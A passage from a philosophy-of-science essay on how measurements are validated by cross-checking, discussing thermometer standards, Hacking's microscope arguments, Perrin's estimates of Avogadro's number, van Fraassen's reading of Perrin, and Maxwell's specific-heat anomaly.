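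Passing this test doesn't show that a thermometer is accurate. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4°C and then expands, so identical water thermometers would agree with one another but show about the same level at 0°C and 8°C. According to the NYU notes, Regnault didn't establish that air expands evenly with temperature, and he tested comparability only up to about 340°C. He had good reason to reject mercury as the standard but weaker reason to accept air.

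Regnault also used mercury thermometers in his work to establish the air thermometer. This need not be circular, because an instrument that isn't good enough to be the standard may still be good enough for a less demanding task. For example, a mercury thermometer that reads slightly wrong can still show whether a bath is getting hotter.

Chang thinks science often improves its standards this way, and calls the process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they can't fully justify, use it to make a better one, and use the better one to correct the first. The first standard of temperature was touch. People trusted early instruments because the liquid rose when things felt hotter. Then they used the instruments to correct touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer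 gives the same reading beside each hand, and people trust it over touch.

Investigators corrected the boiling-point standard in the same way, with thermometers that depended on it. Thermometer makers had used boiling water to fix the top of their scale. With these thermometers, investigators found that water doesn't always boil at the same temperature, and that it can get more than a degree hotter in a glass vessel than in a metal one. The temperature of the steam above the water varied less, so they used the steam to fix the scale instead.

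Chang regards this as a form of coherentism, since no stage has a secure foundation. But each correction began with a reading that nobody had planned, so the process differs from checking whether the parts of a fairy tale fit together. For example, water boiling in a glass flask made the mercury rise above 100, though the thermometer makers had defined 100 as the boiling point of water.

### The same dots in two pictures

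Thermometer makers had only a few liquids to compare, but biologists can compare instruments that work in completely different ways. Hacking argues in *Microscopes* that such comparisons are one of the main reasons to believe what microscopes show.

Biologists didn't always have such reasons. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, who founded the study of living tissues, banned microscopes from his laboratory because the lenses of the time blurred the image. As late as the 1860s people were arguing about whether the globules they saw, which were in fact artefacts of the instrument, were parts of living matter.

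Hacking describes a similar doubt about dense bodies, small dots that show up in red blood platelets under an electron microscope. His teacher Richard Skaer expected to prove that they were artefacts of the instrument. He laid slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with an electron microscope. He then stained the same slices with a dye that glows and photographed them with a light microscope. He used the letters to match up the two pictures. Within five minutes of looking at the finished pictures he knew he was wrong, because the dots were in the same places in both.

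An electron beam passing through a slice and a dye giving off light are physical processes with almost nothing in common. If nothing in the platelets caused the dots, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for both to produce the same pattern. This argument doesn't require knowing what dense bodies are or what they do.

But agreement between two methods is evidence only against errors they don't share, and these two methods used the same slices. If cutting or fixing the platelets had created the dots, they could have appeared in both pictures. Biologists have mistaken the effects of preparation for real structures. For years many of them believed in mesosomes, folds in the membranes of bacteria that they saw under the electron microscope. When other researchers froze the bacteria quickly instead of treating them with chemicals, the folds were mostly missing, and biologists concluded that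 the chemicals had produced them.

Hacking also thinks philosophers exaggerate how much theory goes into looking. You need theory to build a microscope, but most biologists who use one know little optics. In one of his examples, a microscope produced images of ring-shaped molecules. Scientists first thought the images were a kind of shadow, and later decided they came from diffraction, the bending and spreading of waves. They changed their theory of the instrument completely but went on trusting the images. The theory of light used to build a microscope isn't a theory about cells, so a biologist who relies on it isn't assuming what the experiment is supposed to test.

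Hacking also argues from the lettered grid. The manufacturer draws it large, with pen and ink, and then shrinks it photographically. Under any kind of microscope you see the same letters that were drawn. Hacking thinks that nobody can seriously doubt that the tiny disc has the shape the manufacturer drew, except by imagining a "Cartesian demon of the microscope".

### Thirteen ways to count molecules

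Agreement between different methods also helped persuade scientists that molecules exist. Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. Nobody could count molecules directly, and around 1900 some eminent scientists still doubted that they existed.

The French physicist Jean Perrin found one way to estimate the number, using grains of resin in water. Air gets thinner as you climb, and oxygen by itself would become half as dense about every 5 kilometres. Heavier particles thin out faster, in proportion to their weight. Perrin assumed that his grains, which were just big enough to see under a microscope, behaved like huge molecules. In one series he counted them at four levels, each 0.03 millimetres above the last, and found them in the proportions 100, 47, 23 and 12.

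So the number of grains roughly halved every 0.03 millimetres, a distance about 170 million times shorter than 5 kilometres. A grain must therefore weigh about 170 million times as much as an oxygen molecule. Allowing for the lift of the water, each grain weighed about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams. An oxygen molecule therefore weighs about 5 × 10⁻²³ grams, and 32 grams of oxygen must contain between 6 and 7 × 10²³ molecules.

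Radium gives an estimate that doesn't depend on resin. A gram of it emits 34 billion particles a second. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted such particles one by one from the jerks they caused in the needle of an electrical instrument. Each particle becomes a helium atom, and a gram of radium produces 39 cubic millimetres of helium in a year, so that volume contains about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ atoms. The standard amount of helium gas fills 22.4 litres, about 574,000 times that volume, so it contains about 6.2 × 10²³ atoms.

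As Coko, in *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories*, notes, Perrin's case rested on thirteen procedures, three of which he had carried out himself with grains. These are ten of the results from the table he published in 1913:

| What people measured | Avogadro's number (× 10²³) | Difference from today's 6.022 |
|---|---|---|
| Friction in gases | 6.2 | +3% |
| How grains thin out with height | 6.83 | +13% |
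| How far grains wander | 6.88 | +14% |
| How far grains rotate | 6.5 | +8% |
| Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | 7.5 | +25% |
| Light from a hot black body | 6.4 | +6% |
| Charge on the particles from radioactive substances | 6.25 | +4% |
| Helium from radioactive substances | 6.4 | +6% |
| Rate at which radium decays | 7.1 | +18% |
| Heat from radium | 6.0 | 0% |

If there were no molecules, it is hard to see why the friction in a gas and the heat from radium should give nearly the same value for Avogadro's number. But the agreement isn't perfect, and eleven of Perrin's thirteen results are higher than today's value. His own three methods gave results 8 to 14 per cent too high. They all used grains, so one mistake about the grains may have affected all three. The agreement is much better evidence that molecules exist than that Perrin's value was exact.

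### What did Perrin show?

Philosophers often say that Perrin proved that atoms exist. Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, thinks this misdescribes his work. Perrin started from the view that matter consists of molecules, and he treated them as hard elastic balls, though other research had already shown that they couldn't be. None of his experiments measures Avogadro's number unless you assume a good deal of theory. For example, if the grains he counted don't behave like huge molecules, you can't learn anything about oxygen by counting them.

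On van Fraassen's account, Perrin completed a century's work on making the theory of molecules testable. Scientists want to work out every important quantity in a theory from measurements, using the theory itself, and they want different measurements to give the same value. Before Perrin, they could work out the relative weights of molecules but had no satisfactory way to find the actual weight of any of them. After him, it no longer seemed sensible to build physics on anything but atoms. Van Fraassen thinks scientists can accept a theory in this sense without believing what it says about things nobody can see.

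You can reply that assuming the theory lets you calculate a number from each method, but doesn't make the numbers agree. The existence of molecules would explain the agreement, and van Fraassen offers no rival explanation. He doesn't think he needs one, because he doesn't accept that a theory's success obliges anyone to believe it. This is a version of the dispute about whether we may infer that an external world exists because it would best explain how things look.

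Both sides accept that the numbers could have disagreed. Van Fraassen himself writes that the results of measurement are "up to nature". In 1905 Einstein predicted how far small grains in a liquid should wander, and *Einstein, Perrin, and Avogadro's Number* quotes his warning that a wrong prediction would be a weighty argument against the theory that heat is the motion of molecules.

### How a theory can fail its own test

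Van Fraassen argues that a theory can fail a test even if people have to use it to interpret the result. Under a rule he adapts from Clark Glymour, a measurement is evidence for a hypothesis only if another possible result, interpreted with the same theory, would have refuted the hypothesis.

Suppose you believe that a gas's pressure times its volume equals a constant times its temperature, but you don't know the constant. You measure a pressure of 2, a volume of 3 and a temperature of 30, in suitable units, and use the law to calculate a constant of 0.2. Then you compress the gas until its pressure is 3 and its volume is 1. By the law, the temperature should now be 15. If the thermometer shows 11, no value of the constant fits both sets of measurements. So the measurements can contradict the law even though you used it to find the constant. Roxanne's way of checking her petrol gauge breaks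 Glymour's rule because no reading could have counted against the gauge.

The theory of molecules had failed a test like this before Perrin began. It takes more heat to warm a gas that is free to expand than one in a sealed container. According to the theory, the ratio of the two amounts is (*n* + 2)/*n*, where *n* is the number of independent ways a molecule can move. A smooth hard ball has three, one for each dimension of space, so the ratio should be 5/3, or about 1.67, but measurements on common gases gave 1.4.

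James Clerk Maxwell, one of the theory's founders, tried letting the molecules tumble as well. That gives six ways to move and a ratio of 1.33, which is also wrong. In 1860 he wrote that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis". Five ways to move would give exactly 1.4, but physicists couldn't explain why a molecule should use only five of the ways open to it. They found the answer in the twentieth century in quantum theory, which implies that some of a molecule's possible motions can't take up energy at ordinary temperatures.

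Maxwell needed the theory to know that this ratio was worth measuring and what value to expect. Without it, he would never have noticed anything odd about 1.4. But the theory had no influence on how much heat the gas absorbed, and the measured ratio was not the one he wanted.

### Doubting every observation at once

People can therefore do more than compare their beliefs with each other, even though every test relies on other beliefs. The belief that the ratio is 1.4 came from measuring gases, not from its fit with what Maxwell already thought, and it forced him to reconsider his theory. Davidson could still say that the measurement only *caused* a belief, which then conflicted with others. Even so, something other than physicists' beliefs determined which beliefs they had to reconcile.

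A sceptic who doubts a single observation can take part in the testing by asking for different glass, a second microscope or a method that doesn't use grains. A sceptic who doubts every observation at once can't, because they would doubt the result of each new check too. Hacking says only this second kind of sceptic could think the microscopes create the structures they show, and he doesn't try to persuade them.

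Thomas Nagel, whom Sosa quotes, explains why adding more tests doesn't help. Our reasons for each belief are further beliefs, and Nagel asks whether most of our beliefs might be false together. If they were, their apparent support for each other would be misleading too.

A demon imitating our world would have to produce Maxwell's 1.4 and Skaer's dots. Its victims would still get unwelcome results and have to change their theories to fit them. They would correctly believe that the results didn't come from their own expectations, but they would be mistaken about the actual source. If they made more observations to find that source, they would be using their senses to check their senses, as Alston said everyone must.
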